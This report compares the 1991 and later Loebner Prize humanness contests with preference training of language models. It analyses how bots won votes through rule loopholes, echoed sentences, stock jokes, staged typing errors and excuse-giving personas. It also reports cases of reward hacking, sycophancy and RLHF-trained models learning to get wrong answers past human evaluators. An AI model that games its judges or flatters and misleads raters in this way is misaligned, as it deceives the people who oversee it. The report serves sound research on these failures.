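# Humanness Contests as an Early Case of Optimizing Against Fallible Human Judges

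## Background: judged contests and preference training

A humanness contest is a competition in which human judges converse by text with hidden partners and decide which are people. Some partners are people, called confederates, and the rest are programs, called contest bots. A bot does well when judges take it for a person. The best-known example, the Loebner Prize, ran from 1991 until about 2020. Most entrants wrote scripts of patterns and stock replies that could get through a few minutes of conversation with a judge, and few tried to write programs that understood what the judge said.

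Companies that build AI assistants now also tune their systems on human approval. They start with a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. They then collect people's choices between alternative answers and adjust the model towards the kind of answer people choose. In both the contests and this training, human judgment decides what counts as success, and people misjudge things, sometimes in predictable ways. The contests are a useful early case to compare with today's much larger process because they were small and some of the people involved wrote frankly about how the programs won votes. The comparison may not hold up under closer examination.

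### Turing's game and Turing's forecast

The contests took their form from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), by the English mathematician Alan Turing. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too ill-defined to settle, so he replaced it with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to bring about the wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing's test is whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

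In Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the interrogator may ask about anything, and the sample exchange covers poetry, arithmetic and chess. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. The idea that a convincing player might be slow and make mistakes therefore dates from the paper that proposed the test.

Turing also considered whether a machine might do better with some strategy other than imitating a man. He thought any such effect was unlikely to be large and assumed, without investigating the theory of the game, that the best strategy was to give the answers a man would naturally give. Much of what happened later in the contests bears on that assumption.

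Several pages after describing the game, Turing made a separate forecast about technology. He believed that by about the year 2000, computers with roughly a billion binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Walsh (2017) points out in *The Meta-Turing Test* that many readers have turned this forecast into a pass mark, under which a program passes if 30 per cent of judges mistake it for a person after five minutes of talk. The organisers of a 2014 event at the Royal Society in London used that reading to announce that a bot had passed. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) note in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that Turing never fixed a numerical threshold. The confusion matters because, under this reading, a program could pass even if seven in ten interrogators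 identified it correctly.

Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, describes Turing's imitation game as a philosophical instrument that people have misread as an actual test ever since. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, goes further and argues that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. He cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's learning so that it grows into a form its makers had already intended. Gonçalves traces the contest tradition instead to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whose 1966 program ELIZA played a psychotherapist using scripted prompts and keyword tricks. On this account, the bots in the Loebner Prize descend from ELIZA, and their successes and failures are not evidence about Turing's proposal.

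The historical point about Weizenbaum looks sound. The ban on purpose-built machines is harder to accept as stated, because Turing also asks in the 1950 paper whether a computer with enough storage and speed, and "an appropriate programme", could play the machine's part satisfactorily, which sounds a lot like building for the purpose. Gonçalves does establish that Turing hoped for a machine that learned to converse like a human, mistakes included, and disliked the idea of coaching one to do it.

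### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded the Loebner Prize, and the psychologist Robert Epstein organised the first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who was one of the referees that day, reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that Loebner required only a competition every year and a prize at every competition, so some program had to win however weak the field. Each judge ranked the hidden partners from least to most human, and the program with the best average rank won. The 1991 award was $1,500 and went to a program that five of the ten judges had taken for a person. Loebner reportedly set aside a further $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test. The application form gave the aim as "to further the scientific understanding of complex human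 behavior". Organisers changed the rules considerably over the following decades, and the last contest, in 2019, dropped the hidden humans and let visitors judge programs that they knew to be programs. Rahimov and colleagues date the end of the prize to that year, while other accounts date it to 2020. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), nobody ever won the grand prize.

### Preference training in three steps

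Preference training tunes a model towards answers that people prefer, or that a model of their choices scores highly. Its usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps in outline.

First, developers show people, called raters, a question and two or more answers written by a language model, and ask which answer is best. Suppose there are two answers, one short and correct, the other longer, more confident and wrong. A careful rater picks the first, but one who is tired or doesn't know the subject may well pick the second. Either way, the developers record the choice but usually not the reason for it.

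Next, developers train a second model, called the reward model, on many such choices until it can predict which of two answers a rater would prefer. The reward model can score any answer, including answers no person has seen. Developers need it because people cannot compare answers as fast as training requires. If tired raters favoured long and confident answers often enough, the reward model will give such answers higher scores.

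In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. This cycle repeats many times. No rater needs to be present, and a habit that showed only faintly in the raters' original choices can now shape everything the model writes.

Some developers replace the human raters with another language model, and some use automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs. In this report, "preference training" means training on human choices unless otherwise noted, because that version most resembles a contest.

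### Proxies and how they fail

A proxy is something measurable that someone rewards in place of what they want. For example, a heart that a user clicks on a message can stand in for the user's satisfaction. Preference training uses two layers of proxies, since raters' choices stand in for the quality of an answer and the reward model stands in for the raters. This is why RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy".

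By the definition in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), using a proxy becomes a problem when it no longer ranks answers in the same order as the true goal would. The two rankings tend to agree early in training, when better answers do score higher, but they can diverge as training continues. People often sum this up as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

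*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model tuned to earn "love" (heart) reactions from its users. Messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2 per cent in a moderately tuned version and 2.8 per cent in a strongly tuned one. Users tend to leave a heart when they are ending a conversation. Both tuned versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, and in one exchange the strongly tuned model answered a line of gibberish with "Bye!". The increase from 2 to 2.8 per cent is a small illustration of optimization pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects for high scores.

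Specification gaming is scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers who work on learning systems more often call it reward hacking. For example, Joseph Weintraub, who wrote the program that won the 1991 Loebner Prize, declared its topic to be "whimsical conversation", so its nonsense still counted as on topic. Shieber called this a loophole and thought Weintraub heartily deserved to win for finding it.

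Rater exploitation, a narrower term, means gaining approval through raters' errors and biases, without the quality that raters are there to reward. For example, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes models that became better, after RLHF, at getting human evaluators to approve wrong answers to hard questions. The paper calls this behaviour "U-Sophistry", with the U standing for "unintended", because nobody had asked for it. A rater who accepts a wrong answer as right makes a false positive error, as does a judge who accepts a program as human. The shared term is convenient, but it hides one real difference, which the table below introduces.

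Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong, as when a model praises a proof with an obvious error because the user seems proud of it. The survey *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) attributes it to preference training, which teaches models to put satisfying people ahead of being correct. Sycophancy is a form of rater exploitation when the flattered user's approval is also used in the next round of training.

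### The comparison

Set side by side, the two processes look like this.

| | Humanness contest | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisers want | Better understanding of human conversation, and in the end a program capable of it | Answers that are correct and useful |
| What earns the reward | A high average rank for seeming human | A high score from the reward model |
| Who judges | A small panel, in 1991 ten members of the public | Raters, and afterwards a reward model that predicts their choices |
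| What does the tuning | The bot's author, usually by hand, between one contest and the next | A training algorithm, over a great many scored answers |

The first two rows differ in a way that the phrase "false positive" hides. A contest bot that fools a judge has done what its author entered it to do, whereas a language model that gets a wrong answer past a rater has done something its developers never wanted. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that the Turing test requires deception and even discourages high intelligence, because a computer that seemed inhumanly clever would give itself away. Fooling the judge therefore counts as gaming the contest only by the standard of the sponsor's declared scientific aim or Turing's hopes, not by the rules. Gonçalves would add that Turing saw deception only as a playful means to an end. That may be true, but the contest awarded its prize money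 according to the rules.

Contest bot programmers typically knew which tricks they were adding and why those tricks might work on a judge, whereas a training algorithm strengthens whatever scored well and can do so even if no one has noticed the trick.

Nobody appears to have compared the contests with preference training in any detail. The two literatures have developed separately, though each contains parts of the comparison. Walsh, a critic of the contests, suggested that the Loebner Prize might be identifying "deceptive prowess" instead of the intelligence it was supposed to find. The philosopher Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, links the high scores that AI companies advertise to the Turing test's reliance on outward behaviour, and uses Goodhart's law to criticize both. Neither argument depends on how anyone trains a model on raters' choices.

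The closest work comes from the other direction, using a Turing test as a training signal. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to stand in for a particular human user. A judge, itself a language model, saw the user's past messages and two replies, one by the real person and one by the model in training. It rated which reply the person had written on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant it was confident that the person had written the model's reply. This score served as the training reward, which was capped at 5. In early experiments, the model had learned to produce replies that the judge found more human than the real person's, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that it was exploiting the judge.

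Rahimov and colleagues argue similarly that in tests with human interrogators, no machine should beat people at being human, and that a machine doing so points to a fault in the experiment. By that standard, even the capped version is worth re-examining. Human participants given the same choice by Wang and colleagues picked the model's chat message over the real user's 57 per cent of the time, plus or minus about five points. For Reddit posts, the figure was 50 per cent.

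*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes what can happen when a model is trained only to satisfy the judge. There too the judge was a language model, and the scores it gave rose steadily during training. But the trained models won none of the paper's comparisons, because they had learned to produce what the judge scored highly, chiefly length, explicit reasoning and surface coherence, while people in conversation tend to be brief and rely on context. Since both experiments used a language model as the judge, they are better evidence about the third step of preference training than about the weaknesses of human raters.

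## How the contest's rules and judges could be exploited

The 1991 Loebner contest is better evidence about human judges, because ten people did all the judging and the Computer Museum in Boston kept the transcripts. Seibel (1992), in *Turing Test, Etc*, describes buying them, 169 pages covering eighty conversations. Shieber prints and analyses several. With these two accounts, a reader can treat the contest as a specification and look for ways a program could score well without doing what the sponsor hoped for.

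### The design

A committee whose members included Weizenbaum and the philosopher Daniel Dennett spent almost two years planning the event. According to Shieber, they saw early on that no existing program had any chance at Turing's original game, so they changed the game to give programs a chance. Each entrant and each confederate chose a single topic, and judges had to keep to it. The committee also banned "trickery or guile" and told judges to respond as they would to another person. Referees, including philosophers and lawyers, were present to interpret these rules.

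The organisers recruited judges through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little beyond typing ability. The committee wanted people with "no special expertise in computer science" to give the programs an advantage. Discover (1992) explains that lay people would know too little about how programs parrot words and evade questions to be sure whether they had met a program or a rather cryptic person.

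The rankings that decided the prize do not show which partners a judge believed were people, so each judge also drew a line across the ranked list to separate supposed programs from supposed humans. The line did not affect the prize. The committee told the judges that at least two partners were human and at least two were programs.

The plan was to have six programs, four confederates and conversations of about fifteen minutes. But three rented computers in the confederates' room failed to connect with the judges' terminals. After almost two hours of attempted repairs, the committee went ahead with two confederates and cut the conversations to about seven minutes so that reporters could meet their deadlines. The programs' topics were Burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk, whimsical conversation, dissatisfactions in relationships and second-grade school subjects. The confederates talked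 about Shakespeare and women's clothing.

### Eight wrong judgments out of sixty

Both confederates finished above all six programs in the average ranking, and Weintraub's program won the prize by coming third overall. Ten judges each used their line to classify the six programs, and eight of these 60 judgments mistook a program for a human. Five of the eight went to Weintraub's program, two to a program about relationships by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, and one to a program that played a seven-year-old girl. No judge classified the programs on Burgundy, martinis or small talk as human.

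The eight cases in which a program fooled a judge were unevenly spread. Weintraub's program fooled half the judges, while the other five programs together fooled them in 3 cases out of 50. If 30 per cent is a pass mark, as many readers of Turing's forecast assume, Weintraub's program passed the Turing test in 1991. He advertised it as the first to do so until Dennett, acting for the committee, threatened to sue. The Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992) was hardly more restrained, opening with the claim that computers had "made history".

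Some judges also mistook a person for a machine. Shieber and Discover both report that three judges made this mistake about Cynthia Clay, a writer who knew a great deal about Shakespeare. Epstein, the organiser, counted two, as did Seibel, who either saw Clay laughing about it with the judges afterwards or heard about it from her. By either count, the judges mistook people for programs at about the same rate as they mistook programs for people, with two or three errors in 20 judgments of people and eight in 60 judgments of programs.

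The instruction to place at least two contestants on the human side of the line may have caused some of the false positives. Suppose a judge is sure that Lisette Gozo, the confederate who discussed clothing, is human, suspects that Clay is a program, and finds the other six contestants, all programs, unconvincing. Without the rule, this judge would put only Gozo on the human side and make one mistake. The rule forces the judge to add a second contestant, and anyone but Clay would be a program. An equipment failure had reduced the confederates to two, so any judge who followed the instructions and rejected one of them had to accept at least one program. With four confederates, as planned, a judge could have wrongly rejected two and still named two humans correctly.

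Shieber thought this rule might explain one or two of the eight errors. Epstein replied that the rule could have forced an error in two cases at most. He added that two judges had ignored the instruction and drawn the line after a single entry, apparently accepting only one partner as human. Shieber answered that those two cases were his point.

Epstein may have conceded too much. There were two confederates, so a judge who accepted only one partner as human must have rejected at least one confederate. By Epstein's count, only two judges rejected a confederate. They would be the same two who disregarded the instruction, so it cannot have forced their verdicts. Shieber counts three such judges, which leaves one whose verdict the rule might have forced.

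Epstein also pointed out that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above one or both confederates. The minimum applied only to the line, not to the ranking, so these judges did find the program more human than at least one confederate.

### The rule: a topic that nothing could violate

A gap in the rule is a way of scoring well that the rule allows, whoever is judging. The forced line is a small example, and Weintraub's choice of topic is a larger one. A gap in the judge depends on someone making a mistake that the rule does not require.

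The other entrants chose subjects on which a program could be wrong. A judge could ask a wine program about wine and notice that the answer made no sense. Shieber observes that "whimsical conversation" is a style and not a subject, and this program's version of it was a series of non sequiturs. Shieber calls the entry unfalsifiable. When the program ignored a question or mangled its grammar, the reply still counted as whimsical, and when it gave an apt reply, the judge could take that as genuine whimsical conversation.

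The ban on trickery excluded the questions that might have exposed Weintraub's program. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked it. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later, but the referees had discussed that technique with the committee the night before, and it fell under the ban. He then suggested asking the same question several times, which the rule also excluded. He could not name a permitted line of questioning that would have caught the program. Dennett had warned in 1985 that restricting judges' questions leads people to drastically overestimate existing programs.

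The rule was also hard to apply. The committee and referees tried testing whether a question was something one might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. On the topic of Washington, asking whether the city has zoos passes, but asking whether it is bigger than a breadbasket is a trick. Asking whether there are many marmosets in Washington seems odd, while asking whether there are many in the Washington zoo seems fine, though one referee thought such questions strayed from the topic. During the contest, a judge asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". While the referees behind Clay were still worrying about whether this counted as Shakespeare, she answered "His brooding" and moved on.

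Shieber argues that the committee confused a domain with a task. Finance is a domain, and withdrawing money from an account is a task. Restricting conversation to wine does not make it easier to mechanise, because answering an unexpected remark about wine takes most of the abilities needed to answer any remark. Similarly, restricting a calculating machine to even numbers would not make multiplication easier to mechanise. The topic limit therefore failed to bring the problem within the programs' reach, and together with the ban on trickery it limited what the judge could ask.

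A vague topic was not enough to win the prize. "Small talk" is nearly as vague as "whimsical conversation", and the program entered under that topic got no votes. Weintraub also won without a vague topic. Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994) reports his third consecutive prize, this time for a program on "Liberal or Conservative". Education Week describes referees moving around the room at that contest to keep conversations on topic. Judges at that contest mistook two of the five humans for programs, and one judge rated Weintraub's program as more human than both of them.

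### The judge: meaning supplied by the reader

Weintraub's entry was a modified version of PC Therapist, a program he sold commercially. He had the idea in 1986 while playing with Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which he found repetitive. Seibel describes the entry as a collection of thousands of quotations and jokes, plus a few rules for rephrasing a judge's sentence as a question. For example, when a judge told the program that it was really trying to let the judge have it, the program responded by asking whether it pleased the judge to believe that.

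*Discover* credited the program with analyzing the grammar of each sentence. The transcripts suggest a simpler method, and Hutchens (1997), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, concluded from later transcripts that the program was probably no more than a descendant of ELIZA. In an exchange that Shieber prints, a judge mentions the unpleasant weather and asks for a joke. The program replies with the old line that everybody talks about the weather but nobody does much about it. This sounds like wit, but the word "weather" or "clouds" had probably triggered it. The program then asks why the judge needs to say that she or he is ready for some fun, reusing the judge's words with the pronouns swapped.

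Weizenbaum had explained decades earlier why this works. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he wrote that speakers credit a conversational partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning that they supply themselves. When a program outputs a sentence, the person works out what a sensible speaker could have meant by it. People constantly have to do this with each other because ordinary talk leaves a great deal out. Shieber also doesn't consider this a defect, since the same sensitivity to faint patterns lets people learn and communicate. But the skill that helps judges understand people also leads them to find meaning in nonsense.

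Rose-Ann San Martino, one of the ten judges, told Seibel that she assumed her partners were "human until proven computer" and tried to have interesting conversations. She was following the instructions, which asked for natural behaviour, and people naturally make that assumption. She noticed that programs repeated themselves and failed to answer questions, but she still felt that Weintraub's program had a personality, and felt "a sort of sadness" when she learned that it was not a person. The committee had some warning of this from its interviews with applicants, who chatted with ELIZA on a laptop that had no wires connecting it to anything. Over half said that they had been talking to a human.

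Contestants could also exploit what judges expected of machines. One judge classified Clay as a computer because no human would know that much about Shakespeare. This judge seems to have pictured a computer as a precise, literal store of facts. Anyone with that picture will treat exact knowledge as a sign of a machine, and may treat jokes, vagueness and mistakes as signs of a human. Turing's imagined witness, who pauses and then gets an addition wrong, exploits the same expectation. It may also have helped Weintraub's program, which was flippant and imprecise, but the evidence is indirect because the judge was explaining why they rejected a human, not why they accepted a program.

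Weintraub also programmed typing errors. The judges' terminals displayed messages keystroke by keystroke, so a judge could watch the program hit a wrong letter, back up and correct it. Other entrants tried this with less care. One program made an error and backed up convincingly, but then typed the correction ten times faster than any person could. Simulated typing errors don't show any ability to converse, and they work only on judges who take such errors as a sign of a human typist.

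Not everyone was convinced. One judge told PC Therapist that PacMan had given more intellectual excitement. Another asked for one direct answer, got pieces of the question back, and warned the program that it might end up in the corner of a local appliance store. Experts at the event claimed they could identify the programs almost immediately, though they may have been boasting a little after the fact. Seibel could usually identify them within a page or two of the printouts. Lay judges had conducted those conversations under the rules, without trick questions, so the transcripts usually contained enough evidence to tell which partners were programs.

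### PARRY and the excuse built into a persona

Discover quotes Epstein as saying, "In our society we're very tolerant of certain kinds of people", and he lists wise men, poets and the mentally ill. Judges will accept nonsense as human if it seems to come from such a person. An author can therefore get judges to excuse a program's failures in advance by giving it the right character.

Shieber calls this "PARRY's finesse", after a program Colby had built at Stanford twenty years before the contest. PARRY simulated a patient with paranoia. As Colby and Hilf (1972) explain in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...*, it searched each sentence for patterns it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. It then adjusted three numbers standing for fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger, a threat raised fear, and mistrust rose with both. It then picked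 a prepared reply that fitted these levels and the topic. If it recognised nothing, it asked what the interviewer meant, continued with the current topic or brought up another, all of which would look natural in a suspicious patient.

Eight psychiatrists each interviewed one real patient and the program by teletype, without knowing that a program was involved. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer model, and asked which one it was. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. They put the same question to 100 members of a computing society, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right. Both results are close to chance, but with only 41 replies, the true rate among psychiatrists could be from about 36 to 67 per cent.

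In the experiment, as in the 1991 contest, the people asking the questions were, by design, not trying to catch a program. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971), an earlier report on the same program, explains that a judge who knows about the simulation starts asking questions designed to detect it and stops asking about paranoia. The design was reasonable for checking a model of paranoid behaviour, but it meant that the psychiatrists who later had to spot the program were reading interviews in which nobody had probed for one. Colby and Hilf say that their model would have failed if expert judges had conducted the interviews themselves, because of its limited grasp of language.

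PARRY's persona as a psychiatric patient also made its errors look like symptoms. In one printed interview, the psychiatrist asks how the patient likes the hospital, and PARRY answers that it doesn't communicate very much with others. The reply doesn't answer the question well, but it is plausible as a symptom. Colby and colleagues had seen errors work against the persona during development, when three clinicians diagnosed early versions with brain damage. The program had misunderstood questions and replied irrelevantly, and the clinicians, who were looking for an illness, took these errors as signs of one.

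The persona can stop a program's worst fault from counting as evidence against it. Suppose an ordinary person gives an irrelevant answer once in twenty replies and a program does so in half of its replies. Each irrelevant answer then multiplies the odds that the partner is a program by ten. But if the human alternative is a paranoid patient or a whimsical poet who also answers irrelevantly half the time, an irrelevant answer leaves the odds unchanged, even though the program has not improved.

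Weizenbaum pushed this to its limit in a parody that Shieber reprints. He announced a model of infantile autism that responds exactly as he claimed an autistic patient does, "that is, not at all", and so needed only a typewriter with no computer attached. The picture of autism is crude, but the logic holds. Someone who may choose which human to imitate can choose one whose behaviour is trivial to reproduce, and a perfect match then proves nothing about the imitator.

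Colby could fairly have answered that PARRY did much more than stay silent. It reacted differently to insults and to sympathy, and it had a mild and a severe version so that psychiatrists could rate the difference. The parody is a stronger objection to treating PARRY as evidence of conversational ability, as later readers often did, than to treating it as a model of suspicion.

People make allowances for a child, but a program posing as one still has to give answers that sound like a child's. In the 1991 contest, one program posed as a seven-year-old called Lori. When San Martino asked what it was learning in school, it repeated its name, and when asked about maths, it remarked that acts are the way we make changes. She decided that it was either a really obnoxious person or a really bad program, and nine of the ten judges classed it as a program.

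Weintraub chose a joking style for his program, and joking also makes people harder to recognise as human. In informal trials, Colby and colleagues found that when a human respondent joked around or ignored the normal conventions of an interview, ordinary judges could not tell that person from a program with limited understanding.

### Circling for points

The standard example of specification gaming in machine learning involves no judge. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players see the goal as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers rewarded the agent for points, assuming that a high score would go with good racing. The agent settled in a lagoon where it could circle and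 repeatedly hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

Weintraub's choice of topic resembles the boat-racing case. The designers assumed that a racing boat would race and that a conversation would have a subject, but the written objectives required neither. Nobody had to be deceived, and anyone who knew the rules could see what was going on. The echoed sentences and staged typing errors did depend on deception, because they would have earned nothing from a judge who recognised them.

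| Feature of the 1991 contest | Where the gap lay | How it produced votes |
|---|---|---|
| "Whimsical conversation" as a topic | Rule | Nonsense stayed on topic |
| Ban on "trickery or guile" | Rule | Judges could not ask the questions that exposed repetition |
| Minimum of two humans | Rule | A judge who rejected one confederate had to accept a program |
| Echoed sentences | Judge | Judges took repetition for attention |
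| Stock jokes and quotations | Judge | Judges found a meaning that fitted |
| Staged typing errors | Judge | Judges associated slips with people |
| A child or an eccentric as persona | Both | Entrants could choose any character, and judges made allowances for it |

Exploits of the rules differ from exploits of the judges in what would have prevented them. Rewriting the objective would have stopped the boat, but more expert spectators would not have changed its score. An expert judge would have discounted the echoed sentences under the same rules. Both weaknesses contributed to Weintraub's win, and neither the vague topic nor the judges' generosity would probably have been enough alone. The "small talk" entry also had a vague topic and did not succeed, and his competitors' ELIZA tricks mostly failed with the same generous judges.

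The weaknesses in the rules and the judges also overlapped, because the rules determined who the judges were, how long they had and what they could ask. The same overlap occurs in preference training. A guideline that tells raters to prefer detailed answers is flawed if detail is sometimes unwelcome, and raters may also mistake padding for detail. If a company gives raters two minutes per comparison, that rule makes such mistakes more likely.

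Shieber's verdict that Weintraub heartily deserved to win seems right as far as the prize goes. The rules promised it to the program with the best average rank, Weintraub broke none of them, and he answered honestly when Shieber asked him in public how to catch the program. Praising the exploit also blames the people who wrote the rules, as Shieber intended. But Shieber's account overstates how much the win depended on a clever reading of the rules. Much of Weintraub's skill lay in knowing what would charm a stranger, and he kept winning when he had to talk about politics. As Seibel remarks, the cleverness was the programmer's, which gave Weintraub a good claim to the $1,500 but did not justify his advertisement.

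### Bigger springs

Shieber's larger complaint is about the effects of holding such a contest every year. He compares it with the Kremer prize, which the British industrialist Henry Kremer set up in 1959 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure-eight course. Paul MacCready's team won it in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*. In Shieber's view, the prize worked because the goal was clear and the task lay just beyond existing technology. The science was ready, and only hard engineering remained. No one received the money until an aircraft had flown the course.

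He then imagines a prize for human flight in 1492, during Leonardo da Vinci's lifetime. As with Loebner's prize, the contest is held every year and always gives an award, in this case to whoever gets highest. A clever man with big springs on his shoes wins the first year. A year is too short to invent the airfoil, so every sensible competitor builds bigger springs for the next contest. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that human flight has made little progress, since everyone is still making springs.

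Epstein, who organised the 1991 contest, said afterwards that there had been little progress in the twenty-five years since ELIZA. Shieber replies that language research had advanced a good deal, through many small results that no annual contest could detect. Once entrants work to raise their scores, the scores can overstate or understate progress. Newspapers read the 1991 result as a breakthrough, and Epstein read it as stagnation.

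Communications of the ACM published the exchange between the two men in 1994, according to Rapaport's review of Shieber's later anthology on the Turing test. *Why a Loebner Prize* presents Loebner's case. He mainly wanted the test carried out, since philosophers had discussed it for decades and nobody had tried it. He also wanted to advance AI, which he hoped would lead to total unemployment, and he saw the prize as a social experiment to test whether one person could spur progress in a field that was ready for it. He insisted on a yearly award because entrants needed to know that they were competing against each other and not against "someone's idea of the perfect program". He did not worry about primitive winners because he thought their weaknesses would encourage others to enter.

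He makes two points about the springs. First, because the contest is certain to be held again, inventors have time for long-term work, and one who needs ten years to develop the airfoil will still have a prize to compete for. Second, he argues that springs are worth studying. Mozart complained in 1781 that the mail coach to Vienna had hurt his backside, and a concerted early effort to fly on springs might have produced the theory of stress and strain sooner and so improved coaches.

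The point about time is weaker than it looks. A yearly prize could still go to the inventor of the airfoil, but it pays nothing for an unfinished one, and in each of the ten years it pays someone for springs. The inventor needs other support, which they could have had without the contest. The early results support Shieber's view. Hutchens reports that PC Therapist had won four of the five contests by the end of 1995, and he judged the entrants no more capable than the programs of thirty years earlier.

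Loebner has a stronger defense against the charge that his prize diverted effort from research, because it attracted few researchers. The museum reported over 130 requests for application forms, but Epstein told Discover that he received few programs beyond the six he accepted. Shieber himself describes the entrants as almost all amateurs, and says that professionals stayed away because time spent trying to win the prize would not advance the field. The springs argument describes the incentive correctly, but in the 1990s few of the people who might have advanced the field responded to it.

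Shieber did not think that better rules would help. He argued that any test easy enough for the programs of the day would be so narrow that engineering tricks would work better than scientific research. His example was the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of evaluations sponsored by the US government, which had no lay judges. They scored programs on a restricted language task, and over several years the entrants moved towards keyword-spotting and template-matching, methods similar to ELIZA's. Replacing the judges with a better measure would therefore have dealt with the staged typing errors, but competitors would still have had the same reason to rely on tricks.

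## How authors tuned their programs to the judges

Authors could look for better tricks in the transcripts of past contests. An author read the conversations, noted which replies had exposed programs to the judges, wrote rules to prevent such replies, entered the new version, and repeated the process with the next set of transcripts. In *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009), edited by Epstein, Roberts and Beber, the chatbot developer Kevin Copple describes this study of real dialogues as an established technique.

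The best-documented case is HeX, which Jason Hutchens, a young engineer at the University of Western Australia, wrote for the 1996 Loebner contest. He gave himself from 1 to 29 February 1996 to do everything from analysis to debugging, reasoning that if a month's work could beat programs that had taken years, something was wrong with the contest. He began by getting the transcripts of all the earlier contests. He decided not to read any books on the subject or download any ELIZA-style programs until he had finished, and he meant to work out English grammar for himself.

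### What gave programs away

Hutchens found that programs gave themselves away most by repeating themselves word for word. A person asked three odd questions will usually object in three different ways, but a program with one line for sentences it can't handle will print it three times. He also thought that longer replies seemed more human than curt ones. He based both findings on his impressions as a reader and gives no counts for either.

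He looked just as closely at how the judges typed. They often sent several sentences at once, so HeX would handle each message one sentence at a time. They nearly always ended a question with a question mark, which he had not expected. Most questions began with a word such as "what", "where" or "why", and the rest began with one of about twenty verbs. Most questions were about either the judge or the program. A program could therefore put the end of a question into a prepared template. In his example, "What is a glooble?" becomes "I don't know what a glooble is".

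The program can do all this without knowing what a sentence means. "Glooble" is a made-up word, and the reply is still what a sensible person would say. Hutchens had found patterns in how one group of people typed when trying to catch a machine, and he could write rules for these patterns in a month.

### Whalen's lessons from losing

Thomas Whalen built systems that answered typed questions about one subject from a store of prepared answers. One of them won the 1994 contest, when each program still had its own topic. In 1995 the organisers dropped the topics and let judges ask trick questions or type gibberish. In response, Whalen gave his program a character with very little to talk about, a barely literate cleaner who read no newspapers and missed prime-time television because he worked nights. The cleaner also had a story about a boss who wanted to fire him over a radio missing from a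 laboratory. Whalen hoped the judges would ask about it, and he wrote answers to the questions he expected.

In the transcript that Hutchens prints, this works as long as the judge follows the story. Then the judge asks whether the program is a cleaner, and it replies as if offended and calls the judge an asshole. When the judge objects, the program answers "I don't know", then "Huh?", then "Beats me", because Whalen had not written replies for that objection. The judge gives up and asks about the cleaner's workplace, but has to phrase the question three ways before it matches a prepared one.

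Hutchens summarises the lessons that Whalen wrote up after the contest. Strangers usually talk about a limited number of topics in a rough order, but these judges were trying to spot a program and said things that nobody would say to a stranger. They preferred their own topics and were reluctant to take up the program's. They tolerated a non sequitur much better than "I don't know". They agreed that Whalen's program had the best-defined personality, but they did not count this towards its intelligence.

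Whalen believed that he kept finishing behind Weintraub's PC Therapist because it specialized in non sequiturs, which he refused on principle to use. The transcript also supports a more ordinary explanation, that his program had no material outside its story. If Whalen was right, the contest rewarded non sequiturs, and the next author to read the transcripts learned from both his result and Weintraub's.

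A non sequitur was better than "I don't know", but such evasions did not fool the judges at the 2001 contest. The International Herald Tribune (2001) describes a program there dodging a judge's question about non sequiturs.

Hutchens used most of these lessons. He wrote replies for ordinary small talk but made sure HeX could also cope with strange remarks. He gave it a large stock of templates to use instead of "Huh?" He followed only part of the warning about offered topics. HeX still changed the subject at random, but only to subjects it had replies for. He also gave HeX a strong personality, though Whalen's judges had not rewarded one.

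### The rude confederate

Hutchens's reason for this came from a human contestant. Charles Platt, a science fiction writer, was one of the confederates in 1994, and the judges found him the most human of all. The Atlantic (2011) reports that he managed this "by being moody, irritable, and obnoxious". Platt had explained his success similarly in *Wired*, saying that he had shown human emotions and had not simply answered the judges' questions. Hutchens read the article, took it as a clue, and made HeX bad-tempered. He also modelled HeX on himself so that its replies would be consistent.

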